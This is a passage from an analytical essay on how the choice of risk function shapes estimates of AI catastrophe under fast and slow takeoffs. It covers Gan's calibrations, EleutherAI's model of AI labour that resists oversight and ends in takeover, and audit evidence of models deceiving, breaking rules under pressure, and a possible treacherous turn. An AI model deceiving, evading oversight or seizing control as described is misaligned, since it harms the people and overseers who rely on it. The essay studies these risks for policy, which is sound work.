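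The gap form's small change, from 50 to 54 percent, comes mostly from the units. In levels, capability ends near 55 and safety never exceeds 7.4, so losing most of the safety hardly changes the difference between them. Even with no safety progress, P would be only 55 percent. If one unit of safety offset five units of capability instead of one, the gap would be A − 5S, and the fast takeoff would give 84 percent. A modeller who picks the gap form without thinking about units could conclude that safety research barely matters.

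Real danger is probably a mixture of state and step hazard. If each contributes half of the slow takeoff's cumulative hazard H, the fast takeoff with calendar-driven safety has a P of 71 percent. The two effects would cancel only if state hazard contributed about 87 percent of H in the slow takeoff.

### Where safety progress comes from

Switching from calendar-driven to capability-driven safety changes most rows of the table by more than 30 percentage points, as much as many changes of function do. Yet modellers often make this choice with little attention, when they write the equation for how S grows.

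Safety progress could easily come from both sources. Suppose s grows by 0.25 a year plus 0.25 per unit of a. The slow takeoff still ends at s = 2, and the fast one ends at s = 1.25. In the fast takeoff, P is 53 percent for the gap, 25 percent for the state hazard, and 68 or 69 percent for the ratio, the unknown safety threshold and the step hazard.

Gan's main scenario is calendar-driven in this sense. At a fixed share of compute, a month of safety research adds the same amount to s whether the AI is weak or strong. Gan also repeats the analysis with a full-speed takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, but recalibrates the hazard so that P stays at 75 percent. This tests whether the policy results hold under a slower takeoff, but it can't show whether a slower takeoff is safer, because the recalibration keeps P the same.

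One can roughly estimate the effect of takeoff speed by keeping the unprotected danger at each capability level as in Gan's 18-month scenario and changing only the time spent at each level. Doubling the times, for a total of 36 months, lowers P from 75 to about 43 percent, while halving them, for a total of 9 months, raises it to about 87 percent. Half of Gan's hazard is state hazard, which alone would favour a shorter takeoff, but the extra months of safety research in a longer takeoff outweigh it.

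If safety research achieves nothing, the order reverses. If P is again 75 percent at 18 months, it is 87.5 percent for the 36-month takeoff and 65 percent for the 9-month one. Whether a slow takeoff is safer in Gan's model therefore depends on how productive safety research is.

### A longer takeoff can be worse, then better

With a state hazard and calendar-driven safety, the relationship between speed and risk isn't even in one direction. For a takeoff of T years, safety has reached aT/8 by the time log capability reaches a. Adding up the hazard by capability level gives

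H = c × (T/4) × ∫ e^(a(1 − T/8)) da, taken from 0 to 4.

T appears twice, once for each effect of delay that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes. The factor T/4 is the added exposure, and the T in the exponent is the added safety work. With c still at 0.0542, the results are:

| Length of takeoff | P |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 50% |
| 2.9 years | 52% |
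| 4 years | 50% |
| 8 years | 35% |
| 16 years | 19% |

Lengthening the takeoff from one year to two doubles the exposure but cuts the average hazard by only about 31 percent, so P rises. Lengthening it from four years to eight also doubles the exposure, but it cuts the average hazard by 69 percent, so P falls. In the eight-year takeoff, a and s rise at the same rate and the hazard never increases.

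A modeller who compared only two-year and four-year takeoffs would conclude that speed makes no difference. Someone starting from a one-year takeoff would find that a modest slowdown raises P, and that P falls below its original 39 percent only when the takeoff is stretched to about seven years. The argument that some delay is good and more is better can therefore fail, even in a model where a long enough delay is very valuable.

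### When the danger ends

These figures cover only the period before a reaches 4, which happens one year into the fast takeoff and four years into the slow one. For a state hazard, this cutoff matters more than almost anything else in the example.

Suppose instead that AI stays at a = 4 after takeoff and remains dangerous, while s keeps growing by 0.5 a year. The hazard then halves about every 1.4 years, and its total over all time after takeoff is 2c × e^(4 − s), where s is its value at the end of takeoff. This adds 14.8c in the slow takeoff, raising its total from 12.8c to 27.6c, and 66.2c in the fast takeoff, raising its total from 9.2c to 75.4c. Rescaling c so that P in the slow case is again 50 percent gives c = 0.0252. In the fast case, H is then 1.90 and P is 85 percent, up from 39 percent under the earlier assumption.

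The reversal occurs because, with calendar-driven safety, both worlds have the same s on any given date and the fast world has at least as much capability, so its hazard is at least as high. The fast world can look safer only if the modeller stops counting its danger sooner. If the modeller keeps the original constant and counts the same four calendar years in both worlds, the slow takeoff still has a P of 50 percent and the fast one has 96 percent.

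If the danger continues for the same period after each takeoff and then vanishes, the fast takeoff is more dangerous once that period exceeds about 53 days. So in this example, speed reduces risk only if the danger ends almost as soon as AI reaches its final level.

Continuing danger has less effect if capability drove safety during takeoff, because both worlds then finish takeoff at s = 2 and face the same danger afterwards. If s grows by 0.5 a year from that point, the fast takeoff's P rises from 16 to 36 percent, which is still below the slow takeoff's 50 percent. If safety can grow only when capability does, s stays at 2, the hazard never declines, and catastrophe is eventually certain in both worlds.

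*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason to stop adding risk once the first superintelligence exists. It treats the creation of that superintelligence as a single step risk. Total existential risk would probably stop rising afterwards, because either a catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence could prevent all later ones. The paper also says that delaying superintelligence adds risk, since asteroids, other natural hazards and other dangerous technologies would continue to threaten humanity in the meantime.

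That assumption is reasonable for an AI that quickly takes charge of the world's safety and does it well. It is much less convincing for an AI that merely outperforms human experts. Thousands of companies might be running copies of such an AI while people still argue about how far to trust it. Even if it could prevent later catastrophes, people might not let it.

### What happens in Gan's model if danger continues

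Gan's baseline counts hazard only during takeoff, and so does Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies agreements between countries to pause. In an appendix to the baseline paper, Gan tries two alternatives. In one, a quarter of the full-speed hazard comes after takeoff. In the other, the final model's state hazard continues after takeoff and declines as safety knowledge grows. By Gan's formulas, about five sixths of the full-speed hazard then comes after takeoff. Gan rescales both versions so that full-speed development still has a total P of 75 percent.

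The table shows how many percentage points four policies take off that 75 percent. Each policy causes up to 12 months of delay.

| Policy | Danger ends with takeoff | A quarter of the danger comes later | State hazard continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for safety research and customers | 58.6 | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety research | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
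| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | 19.8 | 52.3 |
| Using only older models for AI research | 6.8 | 12.4 | 29.8 |

The effectiveness of the minimum shares and the pause hardly changes, while the ceiling becomes about five times as effective and the restriction to older models more than four times. The ceiling and the restriction cause most of their delay near the end of development. Knowledge gained then reduces risk throughout the following period if danger continues after development ends. If danger stops at that point, the knowledge is useful only briefly, and the lab has spent extra months with its most dangerous models to get it.

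The ceiling can look like a weak policy under the baseline assumption, but it does nearly as well as the pause if danger continues. Policies that add a lot of safety work early look good under all three assumptions, which is a better reason to favour them than their score under any single one.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample

The endpoint can reverse a published result too. In their example of disastrous acceleration, from the section on ratios, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume calendar-driven safety. At its original scale, ten times the earlier version, the hazard is

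λ = A × (1 + t)^(−2), with A = (1 + t)^k.

With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 13.5 percent. With k = 1.5, or any k of at least 1, the chance of survival is zero.

Now suppose the danger ends when technology reaches four times its starting level. The path with k = 0.5 takes 15 years to get there and accumulates a hazard of 1.5, for a P of 78 percent. The path with k = 1.5 takes about a year and a half and accumulates 1.17, for a P of 69 percent. The faster path is now safer. If the danger instead ends above about 6.2 times the starting level, the slower path is safer again. The counterexample therefore works only if the danger continues well into the future and safety doesn't speed up with technology.

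In the counterexample, zero growth is the safest option. With k = 0, technology stays where it is, safety continues to improve, and the cumulative hazard is 1. The chance of survival is 37 percent, compared with 13.5 percent at k = 0.5. This contradicts the business newsletter 2PM, which concludes in its commentary on the paper that zero growth is never the safe option once some risk exists. That conclusion generalises from a state hazard. It holds if the hazard depends on technology alone, because standing still then leaves the hazard constant, but not if safety improves with time.

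If the hazard never ends and never falls fast enough, P is 100 percent for every takeoff speed, but the expected time until catastrophe can still differ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can shorten it. In their model of optimal policy, if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 0.5 and the other settings are those of their main simulation, the hazard eventually settles at 0.5 percent a year, for an expected wait of about 200 years. A world that stopped advancing at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year could expect to wait about 1,000 years. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both worlds, but most people would care about the difference in timing.

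### EleutherAI's automation clock

EleutherAI avoids the question of takeoff speed by measuring time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years. It defines time as ln(A/A₀), where A is the amount of AI labour used to build new AI and A₀ is its starting level. Each doubling of A counts as 0.69 units of time, whether it takes a month or a decade.

This works because the model assumes that everything speeds up together. Let Λ be the overall speed of AI development. The share of AI labour that resists human oversight changes by Λ × f a year, and ln A grows by Λ × g a year, where f and g depend only on the current mix of labour and monitoring. The change in the share per unit of ln A is

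(Λ × f)/(Λ × g) = f/g.

Fast and slow takeoffs produce the same uncooperative share at each level of automation and differ only in when they reach that level. In EleutherAI's central estimate, AI labour doubles every five months, and the uncooperative share passes the 10 percent line about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. If AI labour doubled twice as fast, the share would pass that line after about eight months.

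EleutherAI assumes in its model that safety is driven by capability, and this assumption is why takeoff speed doesn't affect the results. EleutherAI is clear about this, and warns that any term tied to calendar time would make the results depend on takeoff speed.

At least one term in the model could plausibly depend on calendar time. From audit scores in five of Anthropic's reports on its models, EleutherAI estimates that known kinds of misbehaviour decline with a half-life of about four months. It divides automation's five-month doubling time by this half-life to get a rate of about 1.27 per unit of automation growth. If automation doubled every two and a half months but problems took as long to fix as before, the rate would fall to about 0.63. EleutherAI finds that the model ends in full takeover by uncooperative AI when the rate falls below its central value. Takeoff speed would therefore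 be decisive in the same model if the pace of fixing problems depended on calendar time.

EleutherAI itself seems to relax the assumption when it discusses *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of a fast takeoff. In the scenario's good ending, developers slow AI progress to roughly a tenth of its previous pace and, by EleutherAI's estimate, invest ten times as much in safety. EleutherAI calculates that keeping the uncooperative share just over 10 percent would take 30 times as much detection and fixing per unit of automation. It considers this plausible if a tenfold increase in investment raises output by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The remaining factor of ten comes from the slowdown, which helps only if safety work doesn't slow down too.

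That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since developers in the scenario protect safety work while they slow capability. But in this model, a slowdown works only by changing the balance between safety and capability. Slowing both equally would only delay the outcome.

### Does faster research lock in a safety lag?

The same cancellation underlies an argument about what happens when AI takes over most AI research. According to this argument, capability research and safety research will both speed up enormously, and if safety is behind at that point, it will stay behind unless AI helps safety research more than capability research.

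Suppose that at today's pace of research, AI would reach a dangerous level of capability in two years, and developers would need four years to develop the safety methods required at that level. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the dangerous capability arrives after 0.2 years and the safety methods after 0.4. The capability still arrives first, as it would with any speed-up that applied equally to both.

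The order of arrival stays the same, but the period of danger between the two arrivals shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. If catastrophe follows as soon as capability crosses the threshold, the shorter period doesn't lower P. If dangerous AI instead creates a hazard of 0.3 a year until safety catches up, and the requirement doesn't rise in the meantime, P falls from 45 to 6 percent.

More generally, speeding up both kinds of research by the same factor leaves the amount of safety at each capability level unchanged, as in the capability-driven column of the earlier table. The argument is correct for the one-shot functions and for a step hazard proportional to speed, because P stays at 50 percent. It is wrong for a state hazard, because the cumulative hazard is divided by the speed-up factor. If a step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the argument is too optimistic.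 With an exponent of 1.5, advancing four times as fast doubles H and raises P from 50 to 75 percent.

The word "lag" can also mislead, because it suggests a constant distance. In the worked example, s grows half as fast as a, so both the gap and the ratio get worse as capability rises. Speeding up s and a equally makes every later stage arrive sooner, including the worst ones.

It is unclear whether AI would speed up safety and capability research equally. Capability research may depend more on scarce chips and alignment more on new ideas, in which case safety research would get the larger boost. One reply is that companies now rely on scale partly because skilled engineering is expensive, and that AI would make it cheap, which could reduce that reliance. Developers could also assign more of their AI researchers to safety. But a company that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so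 the overall balance would change only if companies with most of the world's automated research capacity did it.

The next table shows the slow takeoff again, with AI making capability research four times as fast and safety research two, four or eight times as fast. As before, the count stops at the end of takeoff.

| Risk function | Safety research 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 8 times as fast |
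|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 53% | 50% | 0% |
| Ratio | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Unknown threshold in safety | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Step hazard | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| State hazard | 29% | 16% | 5% |

Under every function except the state hazard, the fast takeoff is safer than the slow one only if AI helps safety research more than capability research. Under the state hazard, the fast takeoff is safer even when AI helps safety research half as much as capability research.

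That exception also depends on the endpoint. If the danger continues after takeoff and safety research keeps its new speed, the three figures for the state hazard become 49, 16 and 3 percent, with the slow takeoff rescaled to 50 percent. Almost all of the apparent benefit of speed disappears when safety research gains only half as much as capability research.

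## What evidence could tell the functions apart

With calendar-driven safety, the risk functions in the worked example give probabilities of catastrophe from 39 to 87.5 percent for a fast takeoff. The catastrophe in these models has never happened, so modellers lack the ideal evidence for choosing among the functions, which would be a list of AI catastrophes with the capability and safety levels at which each happened.

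### Two data points and three curves

Suppose that experts somehow knew the hazard at two points. It is 1 percent a year when A = 10 and S = 5, and 2 percent a year when A = 15 and S = 5. The gap doubles from 5 to 10, so a modeller who believes in the gap form can fit

λ = 0.002 × (A − S).

The ratio rises from 2 to 3 while the hazard doubles, so a modeller who prefers the ratio form needs an exponent n for which 1.5^n = 2. That makes n = ln 2/ln 1.5, or about 1.71, and

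λ = 0.0031 × (A/S)^1.71.

Someone else could leave safety out altogether and fit λ = 0.002 × (A − 5).

| Function | A = 10, S = 5 | A = 15, S = 5 | A = 20, S = 15 | A = 100, S = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Power of the ratio | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Capability alone | 1% | 2% | 3% | 19% |

All three functions fit the data perfectly. At A = 100 and S = 50, the ratio of A to S is back to 2, so the ratio function gives the original hazard of 1 percent. The gap has grown tenfold, and so has the hazard under the gap function. If A and S stayed at those values for ten years, the probability of catastrophe would be 63 percent under the gap function, about 10 percent under the ratio function and 85 percent under the function that ignores safety.

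One problem is that S was 5 both times, and data in which only capability changes contain no information about the effect of safety. In real AI development, capability and safety knowledge have both grown over the years, so a trend over time mixes their effects. An observation with the same gap but a different ratio would be more useful. At A = 20 and S = 15, for example, the gap function gives twice the hazard of the ratio function.

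Even there, experts would have to estimate the hazard from something other than the absence of a catastrophe. Each year without one multiplies the odds in favour of the safer function by e^d, where d is the difference between the two functions' annual hazards. At A = 20 and S = 15, d is 0.005, so a century without a catastrophe would multiply the odds by only 1.65. At A = 100 and S = 50, d is 0.09, and moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take 33 years, far too late for the decisions that depend on the evidence.

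The example also assumes that people can measure A and S. Without agreed units, a modeller whose function fits badly can stretch the capability scale until it fits.

### Where the current numbers come from

Where evidence is missing, modellers rely on judgment. The AI Futures Project gave its figures "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. In its example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Under a safety-case regime, companies would argue that their systems are safe enough and the government would cap their risk. The group guesses that this would lower the chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

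It then converts the 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. That is right for an 18-month takeoff, since H is 0.511 and dividing it by 3 × 18 gives 0.95 percent. If the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average would be 0.57 percent. To enforce any such cap, assessors would have to estimate the risk numerically, and the group notes that an existing risk report by the evaluator METR has no quantitative estimates.

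Gan uses the same two probabilities to work out how productive safety research is. The steps are:

1. Probabilities of 75 and 40 percent correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511.
2. Gan assumes that the safety-case regime has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share of compute and compute itself stops growing.
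3. Waiting for those 12 months adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, which leaves 0.493 for the takeoff that follows.
4. The pause must therefore have multiplied the later hazard by 0.493/1.386, or 0.356. If each month adds m to s, then e^(−12m) = 0.356 and m = 0.086.

This gives Gan's figure of 8.3 percent of later hazard removed per month of research. The method is calibration, which means choosing a model's settings so that it reproduces given figures. Estimating the figure would require observations that could have come out differently. Because one equation determines one unknown, the model matches the 40 percent exactly and would have matched 30 or 50 percent just as well, so the match is not evidence for the function.

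The second step matters most, and other readings of the 40 percent are at least as natural. The AI Futures Project expects a safety-case regime to do more than give researchers extra time. For example, companies would withdraw models they caught misbehaving and would choose safer designs even if those cost more. If measures like these produced half of the fall in cumulative hazard, Gan's equation would imply that a month of research removes only 3.3 percent. Under the same monthly ceiling, even the fastest possible learning would then take about 34 months, longer than Gan's 30-month deadline allows. If research time produced the whole fall but the regime added only six months, a month of research would remove 15.6 percent.

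### What the reruns test

Gan checks how much depends on the 75 percent figure, which is higher than many other estimates. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the group Samotsvety Forecasting that put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

Lowering full-speed risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent in the ceiling model doesn't change how productive safety research must be for a lab to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. This is because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018, so the final model always needs the same proportional cut in hazard. If a regulator kept the original ceiling and full-speed risk was 25 percent, the final model would need about 3.6 halvings of its hazard instead of 5.8.

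The results about racing are more sensitive. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan compares three labs that each choose their own pace with the same labs following a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Takeoff takes 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. When racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, the common rule carries about 6 percent, which is 69 percentage points lower. When Gan refits the model so that racing carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule carries about 4 percent. Coordination still looks clearly better, but its benefit falls to 21 points, less than a third of the earlier figure.

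The explanation for the race changes too. At 75 percent, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65 percent of the difference. At 25 percent it accounts for 44 percent, and the larger part comes from each lab ignoring most of the risk that it imposes on the others. (Both figures are averages, because the answer depends on which cause Gan removes first.)

If full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because delay reduces risk so little that impatience alone would make the labs put more than the assumed half of their compute into capability research. The researchers' median survey estimates of overall risk are below that threshold, but Gan reasonably replies that risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

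Gan also varies the productivity of safety research. If productivity is 25 percent higher and labs keep their pace, risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so risk falls only to 66 percent.

The reruns are useful checks on the inputs, but they all keep the same function, in which safety knowledge multiplies the danger by e^(−s). *Agreements Have a Clock* also uses this function and the same judgments, and Gan writes there that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Agreement among these papers therefore does not independently confirm the risk function.

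### Auditing old models with new methods

Researchers can observe misbehaviour that falls short of catastrophe, but only what their audits catch. In Anthropic's reports, newer audits mostly give old AI models higher misbehaviour scores than earlier audits did, as EleutherAI's risk model implies. The scores run from 1 to 10 and come from Petri, an automated auditing tool. Between reports, Anthropic changed both Petri and the AI models that judge the results, so some of the rise could come from stricter judging.

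EleutherAI recommends doing this systematically, by running old and new audits on old and new AI systems and putting the results in a grid. Suppose successive audits find misbehaviour in 2, 3, 3.8 and 4 percent of an old system's tasks, and later audits stay at 4 percent. The true rate is then probably about 4 percent, and the first audit caught half of the misbehaviour. Running the same audit on successive systems measures how quickly developers fix known problems. To fill in the grid, companies would have to keep old models, old audits and records of how people used the models, including copies of web pages that may since have changed. The results would come late, and the measured rate might level off only because auditors had run out of new ideas.

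The same grid could help distinguish a difference rule from a ratio rule, at least for detection. Suppose auditors catch half of an old system's misbehaviour with one unit of effort and 67 percent with two. Under EleutherAI's ratio formula, they would catch 80 percent with four units and 89 percent with eight. Under a difference rule fitted to the same two results, they would catch 89 percent with four units and 99 percent with eight. Auditors could run this test now if they had a sensible measure of effort, such as the compute they use. The test wouldn't show how undetected misbehaviour turns into catastrophe.

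EleutherAI also asks how well observed misbehaviour predicts the outcome. In its simulations, the chance that uncooperative labour ends below 10 percent rises from 35 to 60 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour matches human labour, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. The signal is clearer when there is five times as much AI labour as human labour, with the chance rising to 79 percent or falling to 22 percent. But every good future in the simulations has a bad counterpart with observed misbehaviour that stays within two percentage points of the good one's, so a clean record can't prove that AI is safe. EleutherAI would also like direct measurements of how well bad behaviour passes from one generation of AI to the next, which affects its forecast more than almost anything else.

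### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

The hazard from AI in use depends on how many chances it has to misbehave, how often it takes them, and how likely each act is to cause a catastrophe. Audits measure only the second of these factors.

EleutherAI reports that in OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary use, the rate of deception fell by two thirds, from about 4.8 percent for o3 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, although the later model is more capable. This fits the gap or ratio form if safety improved faster than capability, and a function of safety alone if safety improved at all. The danger could still have grown if each deceptive act had become more than three times as likely to end in catastrophe.

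Comparing models that one company released around the same time is more informative, because its developers had similar safety knowledge for all of them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but fell short of its more capable Opus and Mythos models. If safety knowledge was about equal, the more capable models should have been less aligned under a gap or ratio function. The result fits capability-driven safety better, perhaps because a more capable model better understands what its developers want. But Anthropic may also have put more safety work into its most powerful models.

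The pattern isn't consistent among frontier models. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than that of the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 found it slightly worse than one of the Opus models on overall misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic replicated one scenario in which Mythos 5 had caused harm, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. Because that test holds the situation fixed, it is better evidence of improvement than a comparison of scores from different audits, but it covers only one kind of situation.

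Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest evidence against making risk depend on safety alone. Anthropic described the model as a striking leap in capability. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, quotes the company as calling it both its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model misbehaves less often but can do more damage when it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses similar reasoning. It supports its risk assessment by noting that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as very low risk. But these judgments show the risk function that Anthropic's assessors have in mind, which may not be the true one.

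Outside researchers have tried to isolate the effect of capability by comparing small and large models from the same family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents break rules when under pressure to meet a performance target. In one of its two families, the larger model broke rules more often than the smaller one, and in the other it broke them less often. The suggested explanation is that capability amplifies whichever consideration dominates a model's planning, such as meeting the target or respecting the rule. If this is right, more capability raises risk when safety training is shallow and lowers it when the training is thorough. Neither A − S nor A/S can represent that, because in both, more capability always raises risk at a given level of safety.

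The evidence that most favours a safety requirement that rises with capability comes from experiments that deliberately make models misbehave. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-4.1 until they became broadly harmful, then retraining them to behave well. Larger models were more susceptible to the harmful fine-tuning, which agrees with earlier studies and suggests that they need more protection. Retraining didn't follow the same pattern, since the only model it failed to improve was the smallest, after fine-tuning on code.

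A single number for safety may also combine kinds of misconduct that change in opposite directions. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 22 and 98 percent for ten model variants, in scenarios designed to provoke violations. Versions trained to reason at length deceived strategically less often than the standard versions, but their rate of open violations rose to around 80 percent. An auditor who worries mainly about hidden misconduct would give these versions a higher S than the standard ones, while an auditor who counts all violations might give them a lower one.

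None of these findings is evidence for or against a capability threshold, because a model that was going to make Bostrom's treacherous turn would also behave well until it could take over.

### Deciding without knowing the function

The evidence makes it seem implausible that, as a general rule, the probability of catastrophe depends on safety alone, but it does little to separate the other families of functions. A modeller can at least report results under several functions, which takes little work and would show when a conclusion depends on one of them. However, a government that has to choose a policy is then left with conflicting answers.

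When it is unclear which function is right, their probabilities of catastrophe can be averaged. In the world at A = 100 and S = 50, the gap and ratio functions from the fitting example give probabilities of 86 and 18 percent over 20 years. If the two functions are equally likely to be right, the average is 52 percent. Averaging the hazards first gives 5.5 percent a year and 67 percent over 20 years, which is wrong because whichever function is right applies in all 20 years. If the world survives those years, the probability that the gap function is right should fall from 50 to 14 percent.

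The weights have to come from judgment, and equal weights favour whichever family has the most variants on the list. It therefore helps to work out which weights would change the decision. In the takeoff example with calendar-driven safety, the slow takeoff has a risk of 50 percent, while the fast one has 39 percent under a state hazard and 86 percent under a step hazard. If one of those two functions is right, the slow takeoff is safer on average unless the state hazard has more than about a 77 percent chance of being the right one, so people who disagree a lot about the weights can still agree on the choice.

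A more cautious approach is to compare worst cases. Here, the highest probability of catastrophe is 50 percent for the slow takeoff and 86 percent for the fast one. This method can't rank policies if the list includes a function under which catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, because every policy then has the same worst case. Comparing regrets avoids that problem. A policy's regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the better option. The largest regret is 11 percentage points for the slow takeoff and 36 for the fast one.

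In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm scaling up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm can't scale back down. The firm and the regulator learn more both by scaling up and by waiting, and the firm may know things the regulator doesn't. The best rule in this model is an adaptive speed limit, for which they prove a worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, makes that path a cap, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The firm may always go slower than the cap.

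A simple case shows why the cap works. Suppose each unit of scale gives society a gain of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 3 if it is bad, but the firm bears only a third of the loss. The firm wants to expand whenever it thinks the technology is more likely good than bad, while society would want at least a 75 percent chance that it is good. If the firm stops below the cap, it must have learned something bad enough to deter it even though it bears only part of the loss, so society also gains from its restraint. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and the cap does as well as direct control. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only rule that provides the full guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

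The guarantee holds whatever the firm knows and however much of the harm it ignores. It doesn't cover errors in the risk function, because the regulator needs to know how harmful a bad technology would be at each scale. Suppose the technology has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the loss from a bad technology is 3 per unit, society gains on average from every unit and the regulator should set no cap. If the loss instead grows with the square of scale, at 3 × scale², the best cap is 1.5 units. A regulator with the wrong function would set the wrong cap and still have the guarantee. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in a regulator relying on its own beliefs while preparing for the worst about the firm's beliefs.

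A regulator who doesn't trust any function can look for policies that help under all of them. One candidate is Gan's "safety floor", which moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. This raises S at every date without changing the path of A. Under every risk function described so far, more safety at the same capability lowers risk or leaves it unchanged. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the safety floor doesn't raise risk in Gan's model, unlike some rules that slow development.

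In practice A might not stay the same. The AI Futures Project expects safety research to speed up capabilities somewhat, and assumes that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. Labs may also respond to greater safety by racing harder. In Gan's race model, requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety leads them to raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Risk still falls, from 75 to 54 percent, but in Gan's function the step hazard from each unit of progress doesn't depend on speed. If faster progress made each step more dangerous, the benefit would shrink and could disappear.
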